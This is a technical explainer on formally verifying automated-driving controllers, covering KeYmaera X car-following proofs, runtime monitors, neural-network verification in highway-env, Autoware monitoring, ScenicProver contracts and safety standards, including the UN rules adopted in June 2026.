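In their study of the ABZ 2025 highway task, Prebet and colleagues proved that a car whose controller obeys certain limits never hits the car in front. They turned the proof into a check on individual actions and applied it to neural networks trained in highway-env. One of these networks completed 1,000 sampled drives in ordinary traffic without a crash, but the check then led the researchers to 538 crashes in the same kind of traffic.

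### A theorem about drives of any length

Their tool, KeYmaera X, is a theorem prover for hybrid programs, which combine discrete steps, such as a controller's decision, with continuous motion. A simplified example from their paper shows how its proofs work. Imagine a toy car p metres from a wall. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, with positive values pointing away from the wall. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and may choose any velocity for which p + T·v > 0. If T is 0.5 seconds and p is 5 metres, the car may approach the wall at 8 m/s, which leaves at least 1 metre after half a second, but not at 12 m/s. The safety claim is:

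```
T > 0 and p > 0  →  [ (choose v with p + T·v > 0;  move for up to T seconds)* ] p > 0
```

The star means "repeat any number of times", so no finite set of runs could establish the claim, but induction can. If the car is clear of the wall before one pass of the loop, the controller's condition keeps it clear until the end of that pass. The next pass then also starts with the car clear of the wall, so the same argument applies, and the car stays clear after any number of passes.

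The highway model is the two-car loop introduced earlier. If the ego vehicle's controller picks an acceleration that fails the safety condition, a fallback takes over. When the ego vehicle is behind the other car, the fallback brakes at the guaranteed rate or harder. A correction stops a braking car from rolling backwards and an accelerating one from exceeding the speed limit. The theorem is that if the ego vehicle starts behind the other car in a recoverable state, the two never collide, however many times the loop runs.

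Between decisions, the researchers' invariant also reserves room for the time left in the cycle, much as the RSS proof described earlier does for the remaining response time. In the running example, the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², the lead vehicle at 8 m/s², and a cycle lasts one second. Suppose the ego vehicle holds 30 m/s at a gap of 110 metres, and the lead vehicle brakes fully from 25 m/s:

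| Time since the decision (s) | Gap (m) | Gap the invariant requires (m) | Surplus (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.0 | 103.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 107.4 | 100.8 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 101.0 | 94.4 | 6.6 |

The surplus stays constant because the lead vehicle is braking as hard as the model allows. If it brakes more gently, the surplus grows.

The researchers also proved a theorem for an ego vehicle that drives in front. The danger in this case is that the car behind accelerates, and the ego vehicle avoids a collision by accelerating too. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and the car behind at 30 m/s, the speed limit is 40 m/s, and both can accelerate at 5 m/s². If both accelerate to the limit, the car behind gains 12.5 metres, so the initial gap must be longer than that.

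Each theorem involves only one other car. An ego vehicle between two others might have to brake for one and accelerate for the other, and neither theorem covers that. The neural network experiments cover only driving behind another car.

Neither theorem fixes the speed limit, the braking rates or the cycle time. The same proof therefore covers many different cars, and even a car whose reaction time and braking power vary during the drive, as long as both stay within the stated limits. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for driving behind in about 15 seconds and all eight proofs in the study in three minutes, not counting the time spent writing them. The material for repeating the study is in LS-Lab (2025), the research group's software archive.

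### From the theorem to a check on one action

The controller in the theorem is only a description of safe choices. The software in the car may be a neural network that nobody designed to follow it. ModelPlex, a technique that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed, connects the two. From the proved controller, it derives a formula that relates the values before a decision to the values after it. The formula is true only if the proved controller could have made the same change. For the toy car, with a plus sign marking the new values and t for the time since the last decision, it is:

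```
p⁺ = p   and   p + T·v⁺ > 0   and   t⁺ = 0
```

The software must choose a safe velocity, reset the clock and leave the position unchanged, since only motion may change it. These requirements form a formula that a monitor can evaluate on any program without examining its internals.

The highway networks produce three numbers, one each for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the largest. A tie goes to the slower action. Prebet and colleagues wrote a second version of their controller with these three outputs and proved that it can do nothing the original could not, so the theorem applies to it as well. They then used ModelPlex to derive the check and simplified the result, again with proof. For the speeds and limits in the running example, it comes down to this:

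| Chosen action | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Brake | none |
| Hold speed | gap above 103.4 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | gap above 119.9 m |

These are the same distances as in the earlier braking calculations. ModelPlex adds a machine-checked link between the formula and the theorem, which rules out derivation errors and missed cases.

The simplified table depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state is already recoverable, which is why braking passes at any gap. If the state is not recoverable, the table guarantees nothing, even for a car that brakes. The second is that the software around the network turns the output "brake" into actual braking at the guaranteed rate or more. This was false in highway-env's default set-up.

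### Overriding, choosing or proving

Suppose the gap is 110 metres and the network rates accelerating highest, then holding speed, then braking. Accelerating fails the check and holding speed passes. Prebet and colleagues used the check in three ways, each of which leads to a different outcome here.

VeriPhy replaces the action with the fallback, so the car brakes. The full VeriPhy method also generates the monitor's code, with a proof that the code and its machine arithmetic are correct. The highway experiments used a Python version without that proof.

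Justified Speculative Control (JSC) removes the unsafe actions and takes the remaining action that the network rates highest, such as holding speed. Engineers can use it both during and after training. It normally includes another monitor, which tests whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and JSC intervenes only while they do. In highway-env, the simulated motion differed from the model so often that this test would have switched JSC off in most states. The researchers therefore relaxed the test to require only that the current state satisfy the invariant. Even then, the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the limit, which would also have disabled JSC, so they widened the accepted range. Testers who use such a safeguard should log when it is inactive, so that they can tell whether a drive had no interventions because none were needed or because the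 safeguard was off.

VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2024, examines the network before it drives at all. The engineer tries to prove one statement about every possible input:

```
for every state:   recoverable(state)  →  passes_check(state, network(state))
```

The 110-metre situation would be a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, every action the network takes from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, and the theorem extends this to drives of any length. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the theorem is needed because safety guarantees depend on how a network interacts with its surroundings, so a proof about the network alone can't provide them.

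Most programs for verifying neural networks accept only linear conditions, but stopping-distance formulas contain squared speeds. The researchers therefore used their own tool, NCubeV, which handles polynomial conditions joined by any combination of "and" and "or". When a proof fails, NCubeV can list all the regions of the input space where the network chooses an unsafe action.

### A network with no crashes and 14,917 counterexample regions

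The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. Prebet and colleagues tested it in 1,000 simulated drives that started in recoverable states, first in highway-env's default traffic and then with a lead vehicle that made an emergency stop. In the second test, the ego vehicle could brake only at the guaranteed rate. The default-traffic figures come from Prebet and colleagues' talk at the ABZ conference.

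| Test | Measure | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With JSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | Drives with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Braking lead vehicle | Drives with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

A thousand drives without a crash put the 95% upper bound on the crash rate at 0.3%, but that bound applies only to default traffic. When the lead vehicle braked hard, the same network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives.

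Both safeguards prevented all these crashes. In default traffic, VeriPhy lowered the reward by about 5%, while JSC left it unchanged. The car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps under JSC but never under VeriPhy. This difference fits their designs, since VeriPhy can only replace an unsafe action with braking.

NCubeV then searched the network for unsafe choices with one car ahead. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 counterexample regions, which are flat-sided blocks of positions and speeds where the network breaks the check. The researchers started simulated drives from a sample point in each region. They found 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 with a braking lead vehicle. Braking the ego vehicle would have prevented all 538 crashes in default traffic.

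The 538 crashes are consistent with the clean test in the same traffic. The researchers believe the simulator starts its drives from a small part of the recoverable states, while NCubeV searches all of them. For the same reason, these figures don't give a crash rate. The number of regions also depends on how the tool divides up the space, and a region may be large or tiny.

Prebet and colleagues give several reasons why the network didn't learn to brake in time. Lead vehicles in the default traffic rarely brake hard, so training seldom included the consequences of a short gap. The network also trained with the strongest possible brakes, although the specification guarantees only weaker ones. Finally, training started from a narrow range of states, which left some situations out.

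They therefore trained a second network under harsher conditions. In each control cycle, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and at least 80% of drives were to start in a recoverable state. They also made the network much smaller, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. Finally, they set the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking equal to its maximum of 5 m/s².

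| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Crashes in 1,000 drives with a braking lead vehicle | 996 | 0 |
| Cars in the verified situations, including the ego vehicle | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from them, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them, braking lead vehicle | 3,593 | 8,713 |

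The verifier found thousands of situations in which the retrained network crashed, although the sampled drives had suggested that retraining solved the problem. The crash counts were larger than the first network's, but this doesn't mean the retrained network was worse, because its verification covered more cars and used different braking limits. The counts do show that neither network was safe to use without a safeguard. Runs of 1,000 clean drives did not reveal this, even when they included the manoeuvre that had made the first network fail.

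### The model-to-simulation gap

Several of these results stem from differences between the formal model and the simulator, which Prebet and colleagues call the model-to-simulation gap. It resembles the gap between simulators and real roads, but it arises before any real car is involved. Each difference affects a post-condition that refers to actions by name, such as "when the gap is too short, the agent chooses BRAKE".

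#### Actions that do not match their names

The supplied ABZ agents change a target speed, so a car can accelerate after a "brake" command. Prebet and colleagues point out that the FASTER action also makes the car brake if the new target is still below its current speed. For example, if a car is travelling at 30 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, FASTER raises the target to 20 m/s and the car keeps slowing down.

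A post-condition on the name can thus pass when the car speeds up and fail when it slows down. The tester needs a condition on the motion:

```
name_ok   = (action == BRAKE)
motion_ok = after.v <= max(0, before.v - b * T) + 0.001     # tolerance for rounding
```

With guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and a one-second cycle, a car at 30 m/s must slow to 26 m/s or less by the end of the cycle. Logging whether the action name and the motion are each correct helps locate faults. If the name is right but the motion is wrong, the agent chose correctly and the fault lies in the simulator's settings or the braking assumption.

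The researchers' networks used a different highway-env setting, in which the actions set the acceleration directly. This setting can also be misconfigured, because it takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If an engineer supplies a list of actions instead, the simulator uses only the first two entries as the range. A list of −5, 0 and 5 m/s² would then produce the actions −5, −2.5 and 0, so the "accelerate" action would hold the speed. An agent that cannot accelerate would probably pass every collision test.

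#### Lead vehicles that rarely brake

Gentle traffic weakens post-conditions on the result more than post-conditions on the action. In the earlier example with a 100-metre gap, a mistaken decision to hold speed fails the check on the action at once, but it can pass the check on the result if the lead vehicle doesn't brake.

Action checks are therefore more useful than result checks in highway-env's default traffic, provided the action names match the car's motion. But they can't cover situations that never arise, and the first network broke the rule in thousands of regions that the sampled drives may never have entered.

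#### Crashes created by coarse time steps

The researchers replayed the retrained network's crashes with an ego vehicle that made an emergency stop. In default traffic, 181 of the 4,852 crashes still happened, as did 40 of the 8,713 with a braking lead vehicle, although according to the theorem braking should have prevented every crash.

The cause was that the simulator, highway-env, calculates motion by Euler's method, which moves a car through each time step at the speed it had when the step began, so a braking car travels slightly too far. Suppose the two vehicles in the running example start 0.1 metres further apart than the 73.4 metres they need, and both brake at their limits. With ten steps per second, the ego vehicle overshoots its true stopping point by 1.5 metres and the lead vehicle by 1.26. The ego vehicle therefore gains 0.24 metres, more than the spare 0.1, and hits the lead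 vehicle. With 100 steps per second, it gains only 0.02 metres and stops just in time.

In such a drive, the agent chooses BRAKE in every cycle and every check on its actions passes, but the cars still collide. A tester can repeat the drive with smaller steps before blaming the agent or the condition. When Prebet and colleagues did this, the braking car's crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes the network had caused remained.

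#### Which of the two is wrong?

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty because the case study's written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that this will not always be the right choice. If the specification had described actions that change a target speed, they would have needed a different model and a new proof.

They conclude that highway-env in its current form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. The evidence for this is strong for the default set-up. Better traffic alone was not enough, since the network trained with emergency stops was also unsafe, though that network's small size may have contributed. The study changed the traffic, the starting states and the network at once, so it can't separate their effects.

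### Verifying cruise-control code

A proof about a model also cannot rule out errors in the program that the car runs. CoCoSaFe, a method by Nenchev and colleagues, addresses this by verifying the source code of driver-assistance software. Its contracts have the same form as the pre-conditions and post-conditions of ordinary programs.

The researchers divide the driving task between a cruise controller, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and a lane-keeping controller, which steers. Each has a contract stating what it assumes about the other and what it guarantees in return. The cruise controller assumes that the steering stays within a stated limit and guarantees a speed low enough for the bend. At the assumed tyre friction, that is at most 41 km/h in a bend with a radius of about 17 metres. The lane-keeping controller assumes that the speed stays within its range and guarantees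 that the car stays within 2 metres of the lane's centre. The researchers prove that if each controller fulfils its contract, the combination is safe in their model.

For each controller, they first compute a safe set: the states from which some sequence of actions can satisfy the rules for ever, whatever the lead vehicle or the road does within its limits. They then test the code against this set:

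```
x = any_state()
assume( in_safe_set(x) )             # pre-condition
u = controller(x)                    # the real C++ code
assert( next_state_in_safe_set(x, u) )    # post-condition
```

CBMC, a bounded model checker, searches for any state that satisfies the first condition and violates the last one, whereas running these lines normally would test a single state. Checking one step is enough because the safe set already accounts for later steps. CBMC also finds ordinary programming errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

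Nenchev and colleagues verified seven controllers of types in common use:

| Controller | Task | Result | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | distance | counterexample | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | distance | counterexample | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | distance | proved | 6.1 |
| Neural network | distance | counterexample | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | lane | counterexample | 2.5 |
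| Geometric | lane | counterexample | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | lane | proved | 7.8 |

Only the two model-predictive controllers passed with their initial settings. These controllers plan several steps ahead using a model of the car and its limits, and they had an advantage here because the verification used the same model and limits. The geometric controller also passed after the researchers doubled one of its settings. The cruise controllers that failed all braked too gently when the lead vehicle braked and the gap was short.

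The paper's counterexample to the Intelligent Driver Model may not apply to highway-env's traffic, which follows that model. The paper's formula puts the measured gap where the standard model has a fixed minimum distance, and the desired distance where the standard model has the gap. As printed, it would make a car brake harder as the gap grew. If this is more than a misprint, the counterexample concerns a controller other than the standard model.

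The contracts hold only within the researchers' bounds:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Lead vehicle's braking | at most 2 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle's braking | up to 4 m/s² |
| Speed of both vehicles | 1 to 130 km/h |
| Gap | 5 to 200 m, and at least 0.8 s of travel |
| Time step | 0.2 s |

The limit on the lead vehicle's braking matters most, because an emergency stop is several times harder than that limit. Within these bounds, a gap of 25 metres is enough for an ego vehicle at 30 m/s to avoid hitting a lead vehicle at 25 m/s. But if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 4 m/s², they collide after 2.5 seconds at a relative speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). The proof for the model-predictive cruise controller would remain valid, because it doesn't cover a lead vehicle braking this hard.

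### Assumptions, scale and the specification

The results with the two highway networks are a strong argument for proof. For each network, 1,000 simulated drives suggested that it was safe in the tested traffic, but the verifier found crashes in that same kind of traffic. Faults that occupy a small part of the state space are hard to find by chance, but an exhaustive search can't miss them. The theorem also provided a safety check, and both safeguards that used it prevented every crash in the tests. That result is partly empirical, because the theorem covers the model but not the simulator's use of Euler's method or its occasional impossible speeds.

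Critics of formal methods often object that a guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and both studies illustrate this. Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception, so their controllers always receive the true speeds and gap. For drives with several cars ahead, Prebet and colleagues assume that each car beyond the lead vehicle is faster than the one behind it, which rules out the lead vehicle hitting another car and stopping instantly. This assumption fails when traffic ahead slows down, which happens often and is when the agent needs the guarantee.

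Researchers can deal with an assumption in a proof by stating it, testing it during the drive or proving a stronger theorem. For example, VerSAILLE assumes that computers calculate exactly, because it treats a network as a function of real numbers, but a car's computer rounds. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) address this assumption by proving a stronger theorem in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

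Even a tiny error can defeat some proofs. If the toy car can approach the wall or stand still but can't reverse, standing still is the only safe choice once it is almost touching the wall, and any error that moves it forward causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can occur in every cycle until the car reaches the wall. Letting the car reverse solves the problem.

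Teuber and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model of cruise control that an earlier study had proved safe. The proof allowed the car to rely on braking at exactly its maximum rate, so slightly weaker braking would invalidate it. They revised the model, proved it safe again and verified a 256-neuron network, allowing for errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when they ignored errors. They verified a second network, which chooses between three actions, in one minute with a much smaller error allowance. Verification of trained networks can therefore succeed as well as find faults. The retrained highway network's verification may have the same weakness, because its guaranteed braking equalled its maximum, which left no room for weaker brakes.

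Network size is a harder limit on verification. Prebet and colleagues cut their second network from 512 neurons to 32, partly to keep verification practical. In the CoCoSaFe study, CBMC alone timed out after one hour on a network with only 151 parameters. Nenchev and colleagues got a result by splitting the task. They checked the surrounding code with a tiny substitute network and verified the real network with Marabou, a dedicated network verifier, which took one minute.

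All these networks receive a few positions and speeds. An agent that drives from camera images is harder to verify, both because its network is larger and because someone would have to define mathematically which images show a lead vehicle 100 metres away. Network size does not affect VeriPhy and JSC, which evaluate the formula once per cycle without analysing the network, but they still need correct values for the speeds and the gap.

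A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. The highway theorem only rules out collisions, so a network that always braked would pass verification.

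## How can proofs, runtime checks and scenario tests support one another?

One could prove that a network that always brakes never hits the car in front, but the network would fail any scenario test that required it to reach a destination. Scenario tests miss failures too. The first highway network completed 1,000 simulated drives without a crash, and only the search based on the proof found the situations in which it crashed.

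| | Formal verification | Runtime check | Scenario-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A model or program, a specification and assumptions | Conditions, and the values of speed, gap and action in each cycle | A starting situation, the other vehicles' behaviour and a criterion for passing |
| What it covers | Every case the model allows | The drive being monitored | The situations that testers chose or generated |
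| Meaning of a success | The property holds in the model | The conditions held in this drive, or their trigger never became true | The agent met the criterion in these runs |
| Meaning of a failure | A counterexample, which may exist only in the model; a search that times out settles nothing | A condition failed at a known moment, because of the agent, an assumption or the simulator | The agent failed in a situation that testers can replay, though it may have been unavoidable |
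| Remaining assumptions | The model matches the car, and the specification is the right one | The conditions are the right ones, and the monitor's data are correct | The simulator is realistic, and untested situations resemble tested ones |

A proof gives runtime checks and scenario tests a condition worth checking and a list of assumptions to test. For example, a proof may assume that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The proof cannot establish this, but a monitor can measure the lead vehicle's braking in every cycle, and a scenario can make it brake at exactly that rate.

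### Testing a proof at the edges of its assumptions

Corroborative Verification and Validation, a plan by Schwammberger and colleagues, combines three kinds of evidence: proofs about the design, simulated tests, and experiments with test rigs or real vehicles. Proofs have the widest coverage, physical tests are the most realistic, and simulation falls between them on both. Each can correct the others. A simulated run may expose a false assumption in a proof, and measurements from a real vehicle can show that a simulator is inaccurate.

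The plan is to corroborate claims in Popper's stricter sense, which requires a claim to survive an attempt to refute it, not just to have consistent results. Schwammberger and colleagues therefore propose testing at the boundaries of a proof's assumptions and of its permitted starting conditions. For car-following, a tester could start the running example at a gap of 73.5 metres, just above the 73.4 metres needed for a recoverable state, with the ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 25 m/s. Both vehicles would then brake until they stop.

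| Test | Result with exact motion |
|---|---|
| Every assumption at its limit: the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle at 4 m/s² without delay | The ego vehicle stops 6 cm short |
| The lead vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² | Collision at 5.9 m/s |
| The ego vehicle brakes at 3.8 m/s² | Collision at 6.7 m/s |
| The ego vehicle starts to brake 0.2 seconds late | Collision at 6.9 m/s |

The theorem rules out a collision in the first row, so if one occurred, the proof, its translation into code or the simulator would be wrong. In highway-env, at its default of 15 steps per second, this test would end in a slight collision because Euler's method moves braking cars too far. A single boundary test could thus reveal a simulator error that ordinary traffic would rarely expose.

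Each of the other rows breaks an assumption of the theorem, so their collisions don't refute it. These rows show how much protection is left when an assumption is slightly wrong. Here, brakes 5% weaker than assumed turn a safe stop into a collision at 24 km/h, so a team would want a margin on top of the proved distance.

Schwammberger and colleagues also suggest simulating situations in which separately proved properties may require conflicting actions. A natural candidate is an ego vehicle between two others, a case that neither highway theorem covers.

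The 2022 paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. The cruise-control tests by Chou and colleagues offer some indirect support, since the Comma AI software broke a rule more often when runs started on the boundary of the safe set than when they started inside it. No one has yet shown how many extra faults the full process finds, or whether finding them justifies the effort of writing the proofs.

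### Monitoring a proof's assumptions in Autoware

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, combined a proof with simulation. Autoware is an open-source driving system that developers also use on real roads. Its planner produces a path as a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed. Its trajectory-following controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow them. In this study, the controller followed a path rather than another car.

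A model of the real controller would contain trigonometric functions and filters that are hard to reason about in KeYmaera X. Ishii therefore adapted a simpler model, in which the controller may choose any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints. The constraints require, for example, that the waypoint be close to the arc the car is travelling on and that the car have enough distance left to reach the right speed.

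Ishii proved two properties of this model. The safety property is that the car stays within a narrow band around the arc and has a suitable speed whenever it is close to the waypoint. The other property is that from any such state, with the waypoint still ahead, some sequence of control choices brings the car to it.

The proof applies to Autoware only while Autoware satisfies the model's constraints. Ishii added code to the controller to record the necessary values, then wrote a monitor that evaluates the constraints on the recorded drives. This is a manual version of what ModelPlex does automatically.

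Ishii ran 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each in both a simple simulator supplied with Autoware and AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. The monitor divided the drives into windows that each ended when the car reached or passed one target waypoint. The table shows the results when the car had to come within 0.2 metres of the waypoint and within 0.8 m/s of its planned speed.

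| Result for the window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Constraints held, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Constraints broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Constraints broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

In every window where the constraints held, the car reached its target. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because it proves only that a suitable sequence of control choices exists, not that Autoware will choose it. The evidence that Autoware does so comes from simulations, with roughly 2,000 windows per simulator. Many windows share a drive and some overlap, so they aren't 2,000 independent tests.

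Ishii repeated the analysis with other tolerances to find out how accurately Autoware follows its path. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of windows in which the constraints held fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. Relaxing the tolerance to 0.8 metres raised the share only slightly above the figures in the table. The constraints best matched the car's behaviour with tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s, which Ishii reports as the controller's accuracy.

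An engineer could use such figures as margins in a car-following rule, where the speed error would matter far more than the position error. If the planner sets a speed of 30 m/s and the car travels at 30.8 m/s, its stopping distance when braking at 4 m/s² grows by 6.1 metres. These drives were on city streets, so the actual error at 30 m/s would need to be measured separately.

The proof gives no guarantee for about a sixth of the windows in the simple simulator and almost a quarter in AWSIM. Some of these windows contained accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², although the monitor allowed only 1.5 m/s². The analysis also leaves out 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM, where planning or control failed and produced no log. Ishii could not determine the exact cause of the AWSIM failures. A claim about Autoware as a whole would have to account for these failures. Collision avoidance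 is left for future work.

### Contracts backed by proof, testing or assumption

Ishii's proof and monitor cover a single controller. A whole car also has sensors and brakes, and the best available evidence may differ for each. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines this evidence. The tool extends Scenic, the scene-description language that STADA uses.

In ScenicProver, each component has an assume-guarantee contract of the kind used in CoCoSaFe. An engineer can support a contract with a proof in the proof assistant Lean, with tests in simulation, or with an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver calculates the probability that the whole system meets its own contract and lists the evidence behind each step.

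The main case study is an automatic emergency braking system that must always keep its car more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median reading.

| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Correct to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumption |
| Laser | Correct to 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumption |
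| Filter | Outputs the middle reading | Proof |
| Perception in all other conditions | Correct to 0.1 m | Simulated tests |
| Speedometer | Always correct | Assumption |
| Control system | Brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Proof |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a set amount, in at least 99% of runs | Assumption |

When the radar and laser are both correct, the middle reading is also correct, whatever the camera reports. The proof covers these conditions, which make up about 35% of the simulated situations, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, the tool calculated that perception meets its contract in at least 95.59% of runs. It then added the possible failures of the brakes:

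```
perception fails in at most    4.41% of runs
brakes fail in at most         1.00% of runs
either fails in at most        5.41% of runs   →   the system works in at least 94.59%
confidence                     0.999 × 0.999   =   99.8%
```

Adding the two failure rates is safe even if the failures tend to occur together, because the sum is never less than the rate at which at least one occurs. But multiplying the confidence levels requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

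Without the sensor guarantees, the bound was 91.55% for the same simulation time and confidence. Vin and colleagues present this as the result of testing the whole system, but the evidence list in their appendix shows that these tests, too, measured whether perception was correct to 0.1 metres, not whether the car kept its distance. A car can misjudge a distance by 20 centimetres and still stop in time, so testing the 5-metre rule directly might have produced a higher figure than either of these.

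A second case study, of a drone flying along a wall, is a fairer comparison because its baseline did test the whole system. Direct testing gave a bound of 99.61% after 1,752 runs without a failure. ScenicProver reached 99.81% with 1,738 simulated runs, because it could also count 1,980 sampled situations as passes without simulating them. The proof covered those situations, as long as its assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands were true.

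The braking result is weak as a safety claim because it does not rule out a failure in one run out of 18. It also covers only speeds up to 5.4 m/s (19 km/h), with the ego vehicle starting from rest. Vin and colleagues describe the case studies as simplified, and their guarantee applies only to the simulated system.

The bound depends on the assumption that the radar and laser meet their specifications. If the radar or laser failed to meet its specification in 9% of the situations the proof covers, the bound would fall by about 3 percentage points, which is the whole gain from using the specifications. ScenicProver lists this dependence in its output, so a reviewer knows which specifications to question.

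The filter formula in the printed output also appears to contain a mistake. It compares the first and second readings twice and never compares the first with the third. Readings of 20, 50 and 20 metres would give 50 instead of 20. If the program contains the same mistake, the proof could still be valid, because the formula works whenever the first two sensors are accurate. Only tests in the remaining conditions would show the mistake's effect.

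Because the system is divided into contracts, a team that retrains the camera's network has to repeat the perception tests but can keep the proof about the control system. Proofs are also becoming quicker to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof against a statement generated from the contract, so it would reject a faulty proof whether a person or an AI wrote it.

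### What the safety standards ask for

Three voluntary standards cover much of the same ground, and all of them accept simulation as one source of evidence among several.

| Standard | What it asks for | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 (2022) | A systematic set of critical scenarios for automated driving on motorways and similar roads, with a safety evaluation in each | Runs the scenarios, alongside physical tests |
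| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, and a reduction of the resulting risk | Checks known hazards and helps find unknown ones |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe | Can support a claim if the developer justifies relying on the simulator |

ISO 34502 is the closest to scenario-based testing. It limits evaluation to reasonably foreseeable situations in which a collision is preventable, which serves the same purpose as starting a car-following test in a recoverable state. Its traffic scenarios include a lead vehicle slowing down and a vehicle cutting in.

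The first highway network posed the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses. No sensor or brake failed, and the software ran as written, but the network had not learned to brake early enough. The standard requires developers to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Each hazardous scenario that a search or a verifier finds moves from the unknown group to the known one. Ishii notes that ISO 21448 and its companion standard on malfunctions, ISO 26262, both recommend formal or quantitative assurance.

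UL 4600 requires developers to make claims, argue for them and supply evidence, but it does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark. Proofs, runtime checks and scenario tests can therefore all appear in one safety case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims remain true once the vehicle is in use. For car-following, a suitable indicator would be a count of lead vehicles that brake harder than the proof assumes.

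*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) shows how such evidence can agree and still be incomplete. It develops a safety argument for a simulated wheeled vehicle trained by reinforcement learning to reach a goal. One team trained the agent and another verified it. The developers could not see the verification plan, so they could not tune the agent to its tests.

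| Requirement | 500 random tests | Model checking | 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The random tests and the model checker both indicated that the vehicle met its requirements. But the model's probabilities came from 5,000 simulated trials, so the model checker was partly re-analysing simulation results and added less independent support than a proof from physical laws would. Tests near the obstacle then showed the agent failing two requirements, and Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the training and test plans.

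The failure in the unsafe zones is clearer than the failure to reach the goal often enough, because an agent that reaches the goal in exactly 60% of missions would score 57.6% or lower in about a quarter of such test series. The averages are also a lenient test of a limit on time in unsafe zones, because an average of 15.5 steps can include many missions above 20.

The formal properties, as printed, have the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle" swapped. Taken literally, they would require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. Judging by the reported percentages, the analysis probably used the right codes, but a reviewer of a safety case has to check for this kind of error.

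### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Governments have also moved towards the safety-case approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, the first of their kind according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The UN rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, has compiled the adopted version. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date, but a Global Technical Regulation binds manufacturers in a country only after that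 country adopts it into national law. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), had asked for public comments on the draft to help form the government's position, including on possible domestic rules.

Manufacturers must present a safety case and validate the system with virtual, track and real-world tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also run an audited safety management system. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that they must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore has to choose conditions, such as a minimum following distance, and defend them.

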